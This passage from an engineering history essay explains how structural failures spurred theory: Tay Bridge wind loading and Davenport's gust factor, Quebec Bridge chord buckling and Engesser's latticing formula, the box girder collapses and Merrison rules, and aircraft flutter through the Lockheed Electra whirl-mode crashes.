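Stanton measured winds of only 5 to 30 miles an hour, so these figures assume that the formula still holds in a gale. All of them are higher than Bouch's 10 pounds. Baker's estimate of 15 pounds for the night of the collapse is almost exactly the pressure the formula gives for Stanton's boards at 68 miles an hour. But Martin and MacLeod treat 15 pounds as a force 8 wind and give 28 pounds for the top of force 10. Part of the dispute about the Tay is therefore over how to convert wind speed into pressure.

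A designer would need to allow for more than 18.7 pounds, because that figure covers only the front girder and a bridge has a second one behind it. When Baker tested pairs of model girders, the rear one added 20 per cent to the load if it stood one girder's depth behind the front one, and 80 per cent at four depths. A train adds more surface. Gusts matter still more, because pressure depends on the square of the wind speed. *Fatigue Theory* gives a mean speed of 66 miles an hour for a force 10 wind at the height of the high girders, with gusts of 104. At 104 miles an hour, the pressure on Stanton's girder would be about 44 pounds per square foot. But a gust seldom covers a whole span at once, so the average load on the span would be lower, by an amount the designer could not work out from a single steady pressure.

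### Gusts as statistics

Designers nevertheless kept using a single steady pressure for decades. They chose a wind speed high enough to account for gusts and converted it to a load using tests in steady airflow. Davenport objected in his 1961 paper, *The Application of Statistical Concepts to the Wind Loading of Structures*, that this method could not predict how a tall mast or a long bridge would move, or how likely a damaging load was.

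Davenport split the wind into a mean speed and random fluctuations around it. A graph called a spectrum shows how much of the fluctuation occurs at each frequency. A stiff structure simply follows the gusts, whereas a flexible one magnifies those near its natural frequency. From the spectrum and the properties of the structure, Davenport calculated the mean deflection $\bar{x}$ and its standard deviation $\sigma_x$, a measure of how far it usually strays from the mean. The largest deflection to expect in a storm is then

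$$x_{\max} = \bar{x}\left(1 + g\,\frac{\sigma_x}{\bar{x}}\right).$$

The expression in brackets is the gust factor. $g$ increases slowly with the length of the storm, since a longer storm gives more chances of an extreme. A lamp standard that sways once every two seconds sways 1,800 times in an hour, and $g$ is then about 4. If the standard deviation is a fifth of the mean, the gust factor is 1.8. Davenport combined this with a map of extreme winds over Britain, so that a designer could choose a load with a known chance of occurring in any year. The Arup Journal (1970) explained the statistical approach to engineers who designed wind-sensitive structures.

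In his thesis, Davenport credited the Tay collapse with spurring the scientific study of wind on structures, but he also named aviation as an influence. The mathematics came from elsewhere, including a formula for random series that Rice had published in the 1940s. Davenport was also working on masts and suspension bridges, which posed problems that Bouch's stiff railway spans did not. The accident led more directly to practical results, with the official rule following within a few years and Baker's first measurements within five. The statistical theory took more than eighty years. The rule made bridges safer before anyone could calculate the effect of gusts, but it probably required more steel than necessary. Baker considered 56 pounds far more than the Forth Bridge would ever meet, and Davenport also thought it too high.

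Davenport's later theory treated gusts at different points on a large structure as only partly correlated. Baker had used his boards to reach a similar conclusion in 1884, from measurements prompted by the fall of the Tay Bridge.

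## The Quebec Bridge, the box girder collapses and the theory of buckling

The Quebec Bridge in Canada collapsed during construction in 1907, in ordinary weather and under a load its designers had expected, whereas the Tay Bridge had fallen in a gale whose force nobody could measure. The member that failed was carrying only about three-quarters of its permitted load. It buckled, meaning that it bent suddenly sideways under compression, a kind of failure for which engineers had had a formula for more than 160 years.

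### Euler's column formula

If you press on the ends of a plastic ruler, it stays straight at first and then bows out sideways, long before the plastic is crushed. Leonhard Euler worked out the load at which this happens in 1744. Suppose a column of length $L$, hinged at both ends, has bowed slightly, by an amount $y$ at distance $x$ from one end. The load $P$ now acts off centre and tends to bend the column further. The column's resistance is proportional to its curvature, to the stiffness $E$ of the material, and to a quantity $I$ that is larger the further the material lies from the centre line. The two effects balance when

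$$EI\,\frac{d^2y}{dx^2} + Py = 0.$$

A half-wave, $y = a\sin(\pi x/L)$, fits this equation and the two fixed ends, but only if

$$P = \frac{\pi^2 EI}{L^2}.$$

Below this load a bowed column springs back, and above it the bow grows. Doubling the length cuts the load to a quarter. Dividing by the cross-section $A$ gives the stress at buckling,

$$\sigma = \frac{\pi^2 E}{(L/r)^2}, \qquad r = \sqrt{I/A}.$$

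The ratio $L/r$ is the column's slenderness. A steel column with a slenderness of 200 buckles at a stress of about 52 newtons per square millimetre, and one with a slenderness of 100 at about 207. The second figure is close to the stress at which the bridge steel of 1907 began to yield. The Quebec chord had a slenderness of about 35, for which the formula gives a buckling stress of 1,700 newtons per square millimetre, several times what the steel could bear.

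Euler's formula includes the stiffness of the material but not its strength, so it cannot be used to predict the strength of a stocky column. It also assumes that the column is perfectly straight, that the load acts exactly along its centre and, most dangerously at Quebec, that the whole cross-section acts as one piece.

### The collapse of 29 August 1907

The Quebec Bridge was to cross the St Lawrence with a clear span of 1,800 feet, the longest cantilever yet attempted. In a cantilever bridge, an arm reaches out over the water from each main pier, and an anchor arm on the landward side holds it down. The lower edge of each arm, the lower chord, is in compression. On the afternoon of 29 August 1907, the southern half of the bridge collapsed. *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* (Pearson and Delatte, 2006) reports that 75 of the workers on the span were killed and 11 survived.

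The designers had underestimated the bridge's own weight. According to Pearson and Delatte, the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, did not require the weight to be recalculated when the span was lengthened. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) found that the error made the calculated stresses in the main chords near the towers fully 10 per cent too low. Manufacture began in July 1904, and nobody appears to have estimated the weight from the finished plans until at least eighteen months later. The commissioners considered the underestimate serious enough to condemn the bridge even if the chords had been sound. But it only hastened the collapse, because the chord failed at about 124 newtons per square millimetre, below the 165 that Cooper had permitted.

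Some of the chords had begun to bend weeks earlier. On 6 August the inspector on site, N. R. McLure, reported that two lower chords were out of line at a joint. Cooper asked what had bent them. The bridge company's chief engineer thought it had happened in the workshop, McLure suspected that some plates were longer than others, and Cooper guessed that something had struck the chords. On 27 August McLure measured chord A9L, in the anchor arm, and found that the bend in one rib had grown by more than an inch in little over a week, to about two and a quarter inches.

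The resident engineer, A. H. Birks, still believed that the bends were old. He knew how carefully the designers had worked, and he could calculate that the stresses were far below the expected maximum. He was relying on the same theory that the bent chords should have led him to doubt, but the commissioners remarked that engineers find such reasoning very convincing.

McLure took the measurements to Cooper in New York. STRUCTURE magazine's *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907* reports that Cooper telegraphed the bridge company in Pennsylvania at 12.16 p.m. on 29 August, telling it to "add no more load to bridge till after due consideration of facts". The company's engineers met that afternoon and decided to wait until morning, at almost the same minute that the bridge fell.

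### Why the latticed chord failed

Chord A9L was 57 feet long and had four upright ribs, side by side, each 54 inches deep but less than four inches thick. Light diagonal bars, called latticing, joined the ribs along the top and bottom.

These bars made up little of the chord's weight but provided nearly all its sideways stiffness. By the Royal Commission's figures for the cross-section, the four ribs were about 250 times as stiff when they bent together as when each bent separately. Euler's formula gives a buckling load of about 190 million pounds with perfectly rigid latticing and less than 0.8 million with no latticing. The chord was carrying about 14 million pounds when it failed.

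If the load runs exactly along the chord, the latticing has very little to do. If the load $P$ is at a small angle $\theta$ to the chord's axis, it also produces a sideways force

$$S = P\theta,$$

which the latticing has to resist. The commissioners tested full-size lattice bars, which began to give way slowly at about 50,000 pounds each and broke at about 60,000. The most heavily loaded bars carried 0.54 of the sideways force. A force of about 92,600 pounds, less than 1 per cent of the load on the chord, was therefore enough to start the damage. That corresponds to a slope of only 0.0066, or four and a half inches over the length of the chord. Once the bars began to slip, the chord bent more, which increased the slope and the force on the bars.

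The measured slope was already about 0.012 on 27 August, so by this calculation the chord should have failed sooner. The commissioners attributed the delay to the ribs' own resistance to bending. They called their explanation tentative, but a test supported it. In November 1907 the bridge company built a one-third scale model of the chord and compressed it until it broke. The lattice rivets sheared "with explosive violence", and three engineers watching closely could not tell which part had failed first. After corrections for friction in the machine and for the model's stronger rivets, the stress at failure was about 131 newtons per square millimetre, close to the 124 in the bridge.

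The commissioners then tested a second model with two ribs and latticing about twice as strong. It bore 37,000 pounds per square inch by the machine's gauge, compared with 26,850 for the first, and failed only when the ribs themselves buckled.

### What engineers knew about large columns

The commissioners blamed errors of judgment by Cooper and by P. L. Szlapka, who designed the chords. They also found that the profession knew too little about steel columns to design such a bridge economically. Engineers could have built a safe bridge of that span, but only by using much more metal than they might have needed with better knowledge.

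The evidence for this was a review of 176 earlier column tests. The largest column tested had a cross-section of less than 33 square inches, while that of chord A9L was 780. Engineers still relied mainly on tests at least twenty years old, made on a grade of metal they no longer used in bridges. Nobody had tested a column of the Quebec type. The designers had access to the most powerful compression-testing machine in the world, but they used it for 78 tests of the bars that would be in tension and did not test the chords.

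Designing the latticing was largely guesswork. The Royal Commission's *A Comparison of the Design for Certain Chords of the Quebec Bridge* (1908) notes that chord A9L had the same latticing as one with well under half its cross-section. Only Baker and Fowler's Forth Bridge had a comparable span, but its compression members were not latticed, and American bridge companies were not equipped to build such members.

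Szlapka had used the only method of calculating latticing that American engineers generally knew. His version of it, correctly applied to chord A9L, would have given a cross-section of 0.37 square inches for the bars. He provided 1.15 square inches, which must have seemed more than enough. The Royal Commission applied the methods it had found by 1908 to the same chord and obtained answers from 0.75 to 7.04 square inches.

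The figure of 7.04 came from a method by Friedrich Engesser, a professor at Karlsruhe in Germany. Engesser had worked on two of the gaps in Euler's formula well before the collapse. In 1889 he dealt with yielding by replacing $E$ with the slope of the stress-strain curve at the stress in question, since steel becomes less stiff as it begins to yield. In 1891 he calculated how flexible latticing weakens a column. If $P_E$ is Euler's load and $G$ is the sideways force needed to shear the latticing through a unit angle, the column buckles at

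$$P = \frac{P_E}{1 + P_E/G}.$$

When $G$ equals $P_E$, for example, the column loses half its strength. A century later, *Stability of Built‐up Columns* compared Engesser's formula with a rival one and concluded that Engesser's was correct for columns of this kind.

Some of the missing theory had therefore been in print in German for about sixteen years. It would not have settled the design, because Engesser's buckling formula concerns how much latticing deforms, and the bars at Quebec tore loose at their rivets. Szlapka had sized the bars with an adapted textbook rule that gave anything from 0.75 to 3.36 square inches for A9L, depending on which column formula the engineer used. The commissioners thought Szlapka would soon have noticed this weakness if he had tried different assumptions. That weakness would have been a good reason to test a model.

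Much of the later testing might have happened without the accident. The commissioners wrote that engineers had widely recognized the gap before 1907, and that two American groups were already considering test programmes. *Some Tests of Large Steel Columns* (1911) described tests of five columns for a railway bridge over the Ohio, and the American government published Bragg and Griffith's *Tests of large bridge columns* (1918). The collapse made such tests more urgent and drew American engineers' attention to latticing. Apart from the textbook rule, everything the commissioners could find on latticing had appeared in periodicals after the bridge fell.

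### The box girder collapses of 1969 to 1971

By the 1960s bridge engineers had largely replaced latticed members with welded plates. A box girder is a hollow beam made of steel plates. The top and bottom plates are called flanges, and the side plates are called webs. The plates are thin, so welders attach long ribs, or stiffeners, to keep them flat. Cross-plates called diaphragms hold the box in shape over its supports. Four box girder bridges failed during construction in just over two years.

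| Bridge | Date | Deaths | Part that buckled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Danube Bridge, Vienna | 6 November 1969 | None | Bottom flange, in three places |
| Cleddau Bridge, Milford Haven, Wales | 2 June 1970 | 4 | Diaphragm over a pier |
| West Gate Bridge, Melbourne | 15 October 1970 | 35 | Top flange near the middle of a span |
| Rhine bridge, Koblenz, West Germany | 10 November 1971 | 13 | Bottom flange, halfway along the cantilever |

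The details come mostly from Engineers Ireland's *West Gate Bridge collapse*. The Open University gives five deaths at Milford Haven and twelve at Koblenz.

In Vienna, builders joined the two halves of the main span on a warm afternoon. They had planned to lower the inner supports straight afterwards, which would have relieved the bottom flange, but postponed this until the next day. As the steel cooled that evening, the bottom flange went into compression and buckled with three loud bangs. The bridge was badly bent but did not fall.

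At Milford Haven, a cantilevered span 61 metres long folded over its support because the diaphragm at the support was too weak. Designers at the time did not understand how complicated the stresses in such a plate were, and the design codes contained little guidance. At Koblenz, the flange buckled at a joint between lengths of stiffener.

At West Gate the contractor built each span as two half-width girders, lifted them separately and joined them 50 metres up. This left each half with a free edge along its top flange, and on the eastern side a buckle of 380 millimetres appeared in that edge. The cross-stiffeners were too flexible to hold the lengthwise stiffeners in place, so the lengthwise stiffeners behaved like longer columns with a lower buckling load. On the western side, workers found that one half was 115 millimetres higher than the other. They piled 51 tonnes of concrete blocks on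 the higher half to lower it, and the top flange buckled. A month later they began removing bolts from a joint in the flange to flatten the buckle. After they had removed 37, the remaining bolts sheared and the span fell.

That operation would have been dangerous under any theory of plates. But the most common weakness in the four bridges was a thin stiffened plate that carried less compression than its designers expected. The Bridge Failure Database's *Steel box girder bridge Koblenz (Rhine River)* gives the cause of the Koblenz collapse as "limited knowledge".

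### Why real plates fall short of the theory

In 1891 the British mathematician G. H. Bryan extended Euler's approach to flat plates. For a long plate of thickness $t$ and width $b$, compressed lengthwise, the buckling stress is

$$\sigma_{cr} = k\,\frac{\pi^2 E}{12(1-\nu^2)}\left(\frac{t}{b}\right)^2.$$

Here $\nu$ is Poisson's ratio, which measures how much a material spreads sideways when compressed, and is 0.3 for steel. The factor $k$ depends on how the edges are held, and is 4 if they are supported but free to rotate. For a plate 10 millimetres thick and 600 wide, with $E$ at 210,000 newtons per square millimetre, $\sigma_{cr}$ is about 211 in the same units. A stiffener down the middle halves the width and so quadruples the buckling stress to 844, which is far above the stress at which the steel would yield.

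An ideal plate stays perfectly flat up to 211 and then buckles. A real one starts with a slight bow, which grows as soon as the load comes on. In a column, an initial bow $\delta_0$ grows to roughly

$$\delta = \frac{\delta_0}{1 - P/P_E}.$$

A bow of 5 millimetres grows to 10 millimetres at half the buckling load and to 25 millimetres at four-fifths of it. A long stiffener behaves in much the same way. The bending adds to the compression on one side of the metal, and that side starts to yield early and becomes less stiff.

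Welding reduces the strength further. The hot metal along a weld shrinks as it cools, but the cold plate beside it prevents it from shrinking fully. This leaves the weld in tension and the rest of the plate in compression before the bridge carries any load. Engineers call these residual stresses. Suppose strips totalling 60 millimetres of the 600 are left in tension at 250 newtons per square millimetre, a typical yield stress for structural steel. The other 540 millimetres must balance them with a compression of about 28, so the middle of the plate reaches 211 when the outside load has added only 183.

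Plates also have a reserve that columns lack. When the middle of a plate bows out, it sheds load to the edges, which the webs or stiffeners keep straight. In 1932 the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán and two colleagues turned this into a simple method for aircraft. They ignored the buckled middle and assumed that two strips along the edges carried the whole load at the yield stress $\sigma_y$. The combined width of those strips is the effective width,

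$$b_e = b\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{cr}}{\sigma_y}}.$$

With a yield stress of 250, the 600-millimetre plate has an effective width of about 551 millimetres and should fail at an average stress of 230. George Winter at Cornell University tested real sections of thin steel in the 1940s and found that this was too optimistic. In its later form, Winter's corrected formula is

$$b_e = b\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{cr}}{\sigma_y}}\left(1 - 0.22\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{cr}}{\sigma_y}}\right),$$

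which gives 440 millimetres and an average stress of 183. The table compares three thicknesses of plate, all 600 millimetres wide. The strength cannot exceed the yield stress.

| Thickness | Ideal buckling stress, N/mm² | Average stress at failure (Winter), N/mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 53 | 103 |
| 10 mm | 211 | 183 |
| 20 mm | 844 | 250 |

The thinnest plate bears nearly twice its buckling stress because its edges can carry much more stress after the middle buckles. The thickest plate yields before it buckles. The 10-millimetre plate is weaker than either simple theory predicts, because buckling and yielding occur at nearly the same stress and each makes the other worse. Winter tested light sections, so heavily welded bridge plates could be weaker still.

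### How much theory was already there

Bridge designers of the 1960s could have read nearly all of this. Timoshenko had explained buckling in built-up columns and thin webs to American civil engineers in a 1930 paper. Aircraft designers had used effective widths since the 1930s. They also knew that thin cylinders could collapse at a small fraction of their calculated buckling load, and in 1941 von Kármán and Hsue-shen Tsien showed why. The load such a shell can carry drops sharply once it buckles, so a small dent can make it buckle before it reaches the calculated load.

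Warner Koiter, a Dutch engineer, made this into a general theory in a thesis finished during the Second World War and published in 1945. He showed that the effect of an imperfection depends on what happens just after buckling. If the structure can still take more load, as a single flat plate can, small imperfections do limited harm. If the load it can carry falls equally whichever way it buckles, the loss of strength grows with the two-thirds power of the imperfection's size. A dent one-eighth as large still causes a quarter of the loss, so better workmanship helps less than one might expect. Stiffened panels can become this sensitive to imperfections when designers save steel by making the plate and its stiffeners buckle at the same load.

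Koiter wrote the thesis in Dutch, and English translations did not appear until the 1960s. Bridge engineers also made little use of Winter's formula or von Kármán's, but language was not the reason. German bridge rules compared the stress in a plate with its ideal buckling stress, and allowed a smaller margin than for columns because plates were assumed to have a reserve of strength. This is a poor rule for a 10-millimetre bridge plate, although it is reasonable for the thin sheets of an aircraft. *Merrison revolutionised design after 1970 UK box girder collapses* adds that engineers often applied old codes, without reviewing them, to the new welded boxes.

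Nobody had a set of measurements of the bows and residual stresses in full-size bridge panels, or a sound method for diaphragms. The article *Box Girder Bridges* concludes that builders cannot predict or control the exact surface of a very large box made from thin plate, and that calculations for flat plates are therefore an unreliable guide. Designers needed to know how bent a plate was likely to be.

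### The Merrison rules

In November 1970, three weeks after West Gate fell, a British minister announced an independent committee on the design and erection of large box girders, chaired by the physicist Alec Merrison (Hansard, 1970). According to Firth's *Learning from history*, the committee issued an interim report in June 1971 and a final one in February 1973. The government applied the interim rules to existing bridges at once. By July 1971 it had partly closed 42 bridges and delayed the construction of 61 others, according to a question in Hansard (1971).

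The rules required designers to allow in their calculations for residual stresses and for plates and stiffeners that were not straight. Rules on workmanship limited how far out of line the finished steel could be, so that its imperfections would not exceed those the designer had assumed. The committee also asked for independent checks of the design and the contractor's method of erection.

British laboratories tested large models alongside this work to study how far imperfections weaken compressed flanges, how thin webs carry shear, and how stresses spread through a diaphragm. Methods for ordinary plate girders often did not apply to box girders, whose flanges are much wider and thinner.

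Some engineers and journalists disputed the rules. Hansard (1972) mentions newspaper articles questioning their validity and a rebuttal from Imperial College London. The college later reviewed the rules' clauses on buckling in a 1974 report, which appears in Bridgeforum's *Highways Agency Reports*. In *Steel Box Girder Bridges*, Lally (1973) told American steel engineers that the box girder was perhaps now better understood than any other type of bridge, thanks to extensive testing and better computer models. Lally was speaking at a steel industry conference, but the research had clearly advanced quickly in the two years since Koblenz.

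The research that followed the box girder collapses built mainly on decades-old theory. The collapses led engineers to apply that theory to bridge design and pay for the measurements it needed. The work on diaphragms came closest to filling a gap in the theory. British bridge standards, and later the European code for steel, adopted simplified versions of the resulting rules. *Merrison revolutionised design* argues that the simplification went too far and that engineers planning very large structures should go back to the original research.

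## Aircraft flutter accidents and the theory of aeroelasticity

Box girder designers in the 1960s could have found most of the theory they needed in print, but aircraft designers had nothing comparable in 1916, when the tail of a British bomber, the Handley Page O/400, began to shake violently in flight. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) lists this as the first recorded case of flutter, a vibration that grows because the structure's own motion draws energy from the airflow. Efforts to explain such cases led to aeroelasticity, the study of how air forces, stiffness and inertia interact in a flexible structure.

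### The tail of the Handley Page O/400

The engineer F. W. Lanchester reported on the vibration in July 1916 for the British Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. According to Kitplanes' *Tail surface flutter*, which quotes the report, the rear fuselage twisted back and forth at certain speeds, and the tail rolled about 15 degrees each way. Lanchester gathered that the pilots found this "terrifying".

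The fuselage was a wooden truss covered in fabric, and it twisted easily. The tail had a left and a right elevator, hinged flaps at the back that raise or lower the aircraft's nose. Each had its own cables to the cockpit so that the pilot would keep some control if one set broke, but nothing stiff joined the two elevators.

Suppose the fuselage twists so that the left side of the tail starts to rise. The left elevator is heavy behind its hinge, so it lags and droops. If it is still drooping while the tail rises, the air pushes that side further up. On the right, the tail is falling and the elevator sits too high, so the air pushes that side further down. Both forces roll the tail in the direction it is already moving. The stiffness of the fuselage eventually stops and reverses the twist, but the elevators lag again and the air again pushes in the direction of the motion.

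The solution was to connect the elevators with a stiff tube. The pilot could still move them up or down together, but one could no longer rise while the other drooped. In the second part of the 1916 report, Leonard Bairstow and Arthur Fage analysed the twisting of the body and the swinging of the elevators mathematically as two coupled motions.

The investigation produced a diagnosis and the beginnings of a theory at the same time, much faster than investigations of broken axles had. This was partly because the vibration came on at particular speeds and pilots had survived to describe it, so Lanchester did not have to reconstruct the motion from wreckage.

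### How flutter grows

A simple model shows how a steady wind can feed a vibration. Let $h$ be the up-and-down bending of a wing and $\theta$ its twist. In still air the two motions are independent. In flight, a twist changes the angle at which the wing meets the air, and so changes the lift that bends it. Bending in turn produces air forces that twist the wing. With convenient numbers, the equations are

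$$h'' + 4h + q\theta = 0, \qquad \theta'' + 9\theta - qh = 0.$$

Two primes stand for acceleration, 4 and 9 are stiffnesses divided by masses, and $q$ is the strength of the coupling through the air, which rises with speed. If both motions repeat at the same frequency $\omega$, in radians per second, the equations require

$$(4-\omega^2)(9-\omega^2) + q^2 = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \omega^2 = \frac{13 \pm \sqrt{25-4q^2}}{2}.$$

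| Coupling $q$ | Frequencies | Behaviour after a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 and 3.00 | Constant amplitude |
| 2 | 2.24 and 2.83 | Constant amplitude |
| 2.4 | 2.41 and 2.68 | Constant amplitude |
| 2.5 | 2.55 | On the border of growth |
| 3 | 2.57 | Amplitude more than doubles in each cycle |

The two frequencies approach each other as the speed rises and merge when $q$ reaches 2.5. Above that value, the quantity under the square root is negative, and the solution is a growing oscillation.

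Whether a vibration grows depends on the timing of the bending and twisting. When $q$ is below 2.5, the wing bends and twists exactly in step in each of the two vibrations. The air pushes with the motion for half of each cycle and against it for the other half, so it adds no energy overall. When $q$ is 3, the twist in the growing vibration lags the bending by about 34 degrees. The air then pushes with the motion for longer than against it, and both the bending and the twisting gain energy. This is possible because the two $q$ terms have opposite signs. If they had the same sign, the coupling would act like an ordinary spring, which can return only the energy stored in it, and the frequencies would move apart.

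A real wing has damping, so an oscillation grows only if the air supplies more energy than the damping removes. With a damping term of 0.65 times the velocity in each equation, $q$ must exceed 3 for this to happen. A designer can also raise the critical $q$ by keeping the frequencies apart. Stiffening the wing against twisting, so that the 9 becomes 16, raises the critical $q$ of the undamped model from 2.5 to 6. If $q$ increases with the square of the airspeed, as Stanton's wind pressures did, the stiffer wing can fly about 55 per cent faster before it flutters.

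The equations for flutter contain no external periodic force. *The Elementary Theory of Aero-Elasticity*, a 1954 series for junior aircraft designers, warned that flutter is "no mere resonance phenomenon". Flutter also differs from buffeting, in which eddies from another part of the aircraft shake the tail.

### Separating flutter from buffeting

Engineers could not easily tell whether a tail was shaking from flutter or from buffeting. In the 1920s the tail of an American monoplane, the MO-1, vibrated about six times a second in normal flight. Smoke tests on the full-size aircraft had shown a wavering wake from the wing roots passing over the tail, which seemed a likely cause. *A Study of Wing Flutter* (Zahm and Bear, 1928) describes the wind tunnel tests that the US Navy began in February 1925 to confirm this.

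Bear traced the air around a model of the MO-1 with silk and wool threads and found the disturbed wake. But a model of a Fokker aircraft had a wake at least as turbulent, and the real Fokker had no serious vibration. Bear then hinged the tail of the MO-1 model so that it could roll. With the elevators fixed, the tail did not oscillate violently at any normal flying angle, even when only the air resisted the rolling. When one or both elevators could swing freely, it rolled violently. The sustained rolling stopped when Bear joined the two free elevators.

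This repeated the O/400 result from nine years earlier and added a comparison that made the wake unlikely to be the main cause. Bear also suspected that the real tail's spars were too flexible. Zahm and Bear acknowledged that their work was mostly qualitative and that much more measurement was needed before anyone could state definite laws.

### Mass balance and the wing flutter of the 1920s

The ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings that roll an aircraft, have to move in opposite directions, so engineers could not join them as they had joined the elevators, which never need to. Wing flutter involving ailerons was widespread during the First World War. The Dutch investigators A. G. von Baumhauer and C. Koning proposed mass balance, adding weight ahead of the hinge until the flap's centre of gravity lies on the hinge line. When the wing moves up or down, the balanced flap moves with it without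 tending to droop or rise. In *Aeroplane Wing Flutter*, Frazer (1929) credits a paper that von Baumhauer and Koning gave at a 1923 congress with starting the theory of wing oscillations. According to Kehoe, engineers usually cured the milder cases that still occurred by adding more balance weight.

The weight has to be in the right place. In a tail that rolls as the fuselage twists, it should be near the tip, because a weight near the root hardly moves and does little good. Small changes in weight also matter. Kitplanes describes several V-tailed Bonanza light aircraft whose tails fluttered well below their permitted top speed because a new coat of paint had made the control surfaces too heavy behind the hinge. At least one pilot felt only a mild vibration, landed, and later found extensive damage.

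Mass balance did not prevent every kind of wing flutter. Designers were replacing wire-braced biplanes with aircraft whose wings had no external support, and speeds were rising. From about 1925, wings began to flutter in bending and twisting, and there were many incidents during attempts to break speed records. A 1927 newspaper article, *Flutter of Death*, reported that the problem had killed enough people to be given that name, and that Britain, the United States and the Netherlands were all investigating it. British pilots with parachutes dived aircraft at more than 200 miles an hour to produce the vibration and study it.

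Robert Frazer and W. J. Duncan published the main British study, *The Flutter of Aeroplane Wings*, in 1928. A wing can bend into endlessly many shapes, which makes its equations very hard to solve. Frazer and Duncan assumed that it always bends in one fixed shape and twists in another, with only the amounts changing. Two numbers then describe the whole wing, as $h$ and $\theta$ do in the model above. The bookseller Alembic Rare Books' description of the study quotes a 1981 history that praises this simplification, their wind tunnel models and their detailed advice to designers.

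A former colleague of Frazer's said in a 1949 lecture, *Flutter and Stability*, that by 1929 flutter theory had a secure foundation and the main ways to prevent flutter were known. That may be a friendly judgment, but it fits the record. People developed the theory as they tried to explain the accidents, so the accidents did more than publicize existing work.

### Theodorsen's air forces

To calculate the speed at which a particular wing would flutter, engineers also needed to know the air forces on a wing in motion. The lift depends on the wing's recent motion as well as its present angle, because each change in lift leaves a swirl of air behind the wing that affects the lift for some time afterwards. The lift therefore lags behind the motion, and in flutter a small lag can determine whether the air adds energy to the wing or removes it.

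Theodore Theodorsen, at the Langley laboratory of the American government's aeronautics committee, solved this problem in 1935 in *General Theory of Aerodynamic Instability and the Mechanism of Flutter*. The solution is exact for a thin, very long wing in ideal, frictionless air that flows smoothly off the rear edge. The part of the lift that depends on the wake equals the value for slow motion multiplied by a factor $C(k)$, where

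$$k = \frac{\omega b}{V}.$$

Here $\omega$ is the angular frequency of the vibration, $b$ is half the distance from the front of the wing to the back, and $V$ is the airspeed. For very slow vibrations, $C$ is 1. For a wing two metres from front to back, vibrating about three times a second at 100 metres per second, $k$ is 0.2. This part of the lift is then about three-quarters of its value for very slow vibrations and lags by about 15 degrees. Once he knew the air forces, Theodorsen could calculate the flutter speed for any ratio of the wing's frequencies.

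*Mechanism of Flutter* (Theodorsen and Garrick, 1940) notes that researchers in Europe also derived the same functions, in related forms, in 1935 and 1936. The mathematics drew on earlier work on wings in unsteady flow, so flutter accidents better explain why the problem was urgent than how it was solved.

Theodorsen and Garrick tested the theory on a large number of wings in a high-speed wind tunnel, with and without ailerons, and with different tapers, engine housings, floats and bracing. The results agreed remarkably well with the theory. For simple wings, the agreement was so close that calculating a wing's properties from its measured flutter speed was sometimes more accurate than measuring them directly. Theodorsen's original study had already shown that flutter involving wing bending and an aileron is essentially different from flutter involving bending and twisting. The first kind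 normally occurs only within a range of speeds, and enough friction in the structure, complete mass balance or a suitable combination of the two will prevent it.

The theory was difficult to apply to a whole aircraft. A calculation for a wing with an aileron needed about a dozen properties, and Theodorsen and Garrick thought finding them was perhaps the hardest step. Tails were harder still, and the two expected designers to rely on flight tests as a final check for some time. In *Theodorsen's and Garrick's Computational Aeroelasticity, Revisited*, Perry (2019) recomputed the numerical results in their three main reports and found some errors, but still called the reports groundbreaking. The theory applies to streamlined wings. Bridge decks can also flutter, but analyzing them requires a different model of the air forces.

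### Testing for flutter in flight

Early test pilots flew a new aircraft to its top speed to see whether it held together. In 1935 the German engineer von Schlippe introduced a safer method. A rotating off-centre weight shook the aircraft at its natural frequencies while it flew at a series of increasing speeds. As an aircraft nears its flutter speed, the air removes less and less energy from the vibration, so the same shaking produces a larger response. The crew would stop when the response rose steeply.

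The method worked on several German aircraft until a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during a test in 1938. The probable causes were weak shaking and poor measuring equipment. In the United States, a test of a Cessna AT-8 in November 1941 came very close to destructive flutter.

Better instruments have not removed the danger. Kehoe gives an example from the 1950s in which sharp rudder movements revealed no sign of flutter at one speed, but small rockets later set it off in the tail fin at a speed 5 knots lower. An aircraft can also go from stable to unstable within a few knots. Similarly, when $q$ is 2.4 in the model above, just 4 per cent below the critical value, the two frequencies are still visibly apart and the vibration does not grow.

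### The Lockheed Electra

The Lockheed Electra was an American airliner with four turbine-driven propellers. On 29 September 1959, an Electra that had flown only 132 hours broke up over Buffalo, Texas, and all 34 people on board died. On 17 March 1960, another lost its right wing near Cannelton, Indiana, killing 63. Lockheed's calculations and tests had shown the wing to be free of flutter at and above normal speeds, and the company got the same result when it repeated them after the second crash.

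The wing needed something to drive it, and investigators found a possible source in the propellers. A spinning propeller is a gyroscope, so a push on it produces movement at right angles to the push. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1961) on the Indiana crash explains what follows if a gust tips the propeller upwards:

1. The engine mount resists and pushes the propeller back down, which makes it swing to the left.
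2. The mount resists that movement too, and the propeller swings down, then right, then up again. Its hub moves in a circle, in the opposite direction to the propeller's spin.
3. On a sound mount this "whirl mode" repeats about five times a second and quickly dies away. On a weakened mount it grows, damages the mount further and slows down.
4. At about three cycles a second it is close to the wing's own frequencies, about 3.5 in twisting and 2 in bending. The propeller then drives the wing, and the wing's motion sustains the whirl.

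Lockheed and government engineers tested this on models, including a one-eighth-scale model of the complete aircraft in a 19-foot wind tunnel at Langley. When they reduced the stiffness of the outer engine mounts, the whirl spread to the wing. With mounts of normal stiffness, the whirl could not make the wing oscillate at any speed below 120 per cent of the maximum dive speed the designers had allowed for. With about half the normal stiffness, it could make the wing oscillate at cruising speed and become catastrophic in 20 to 40 seconds. This roughly agrees with the formula for a mass on a spring, by which halving the stiffness lowers a frequency of five cycles per second to about 3.5.

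The Indiana wreckage supported the explanation. Jagged fractures in the right wing showed that the load had reversed repeatedly, and curved scratches showed that an outer engine had swung about before it broke away. The aircraft had probably also flown into severe turbulence, which could have started the whirl.

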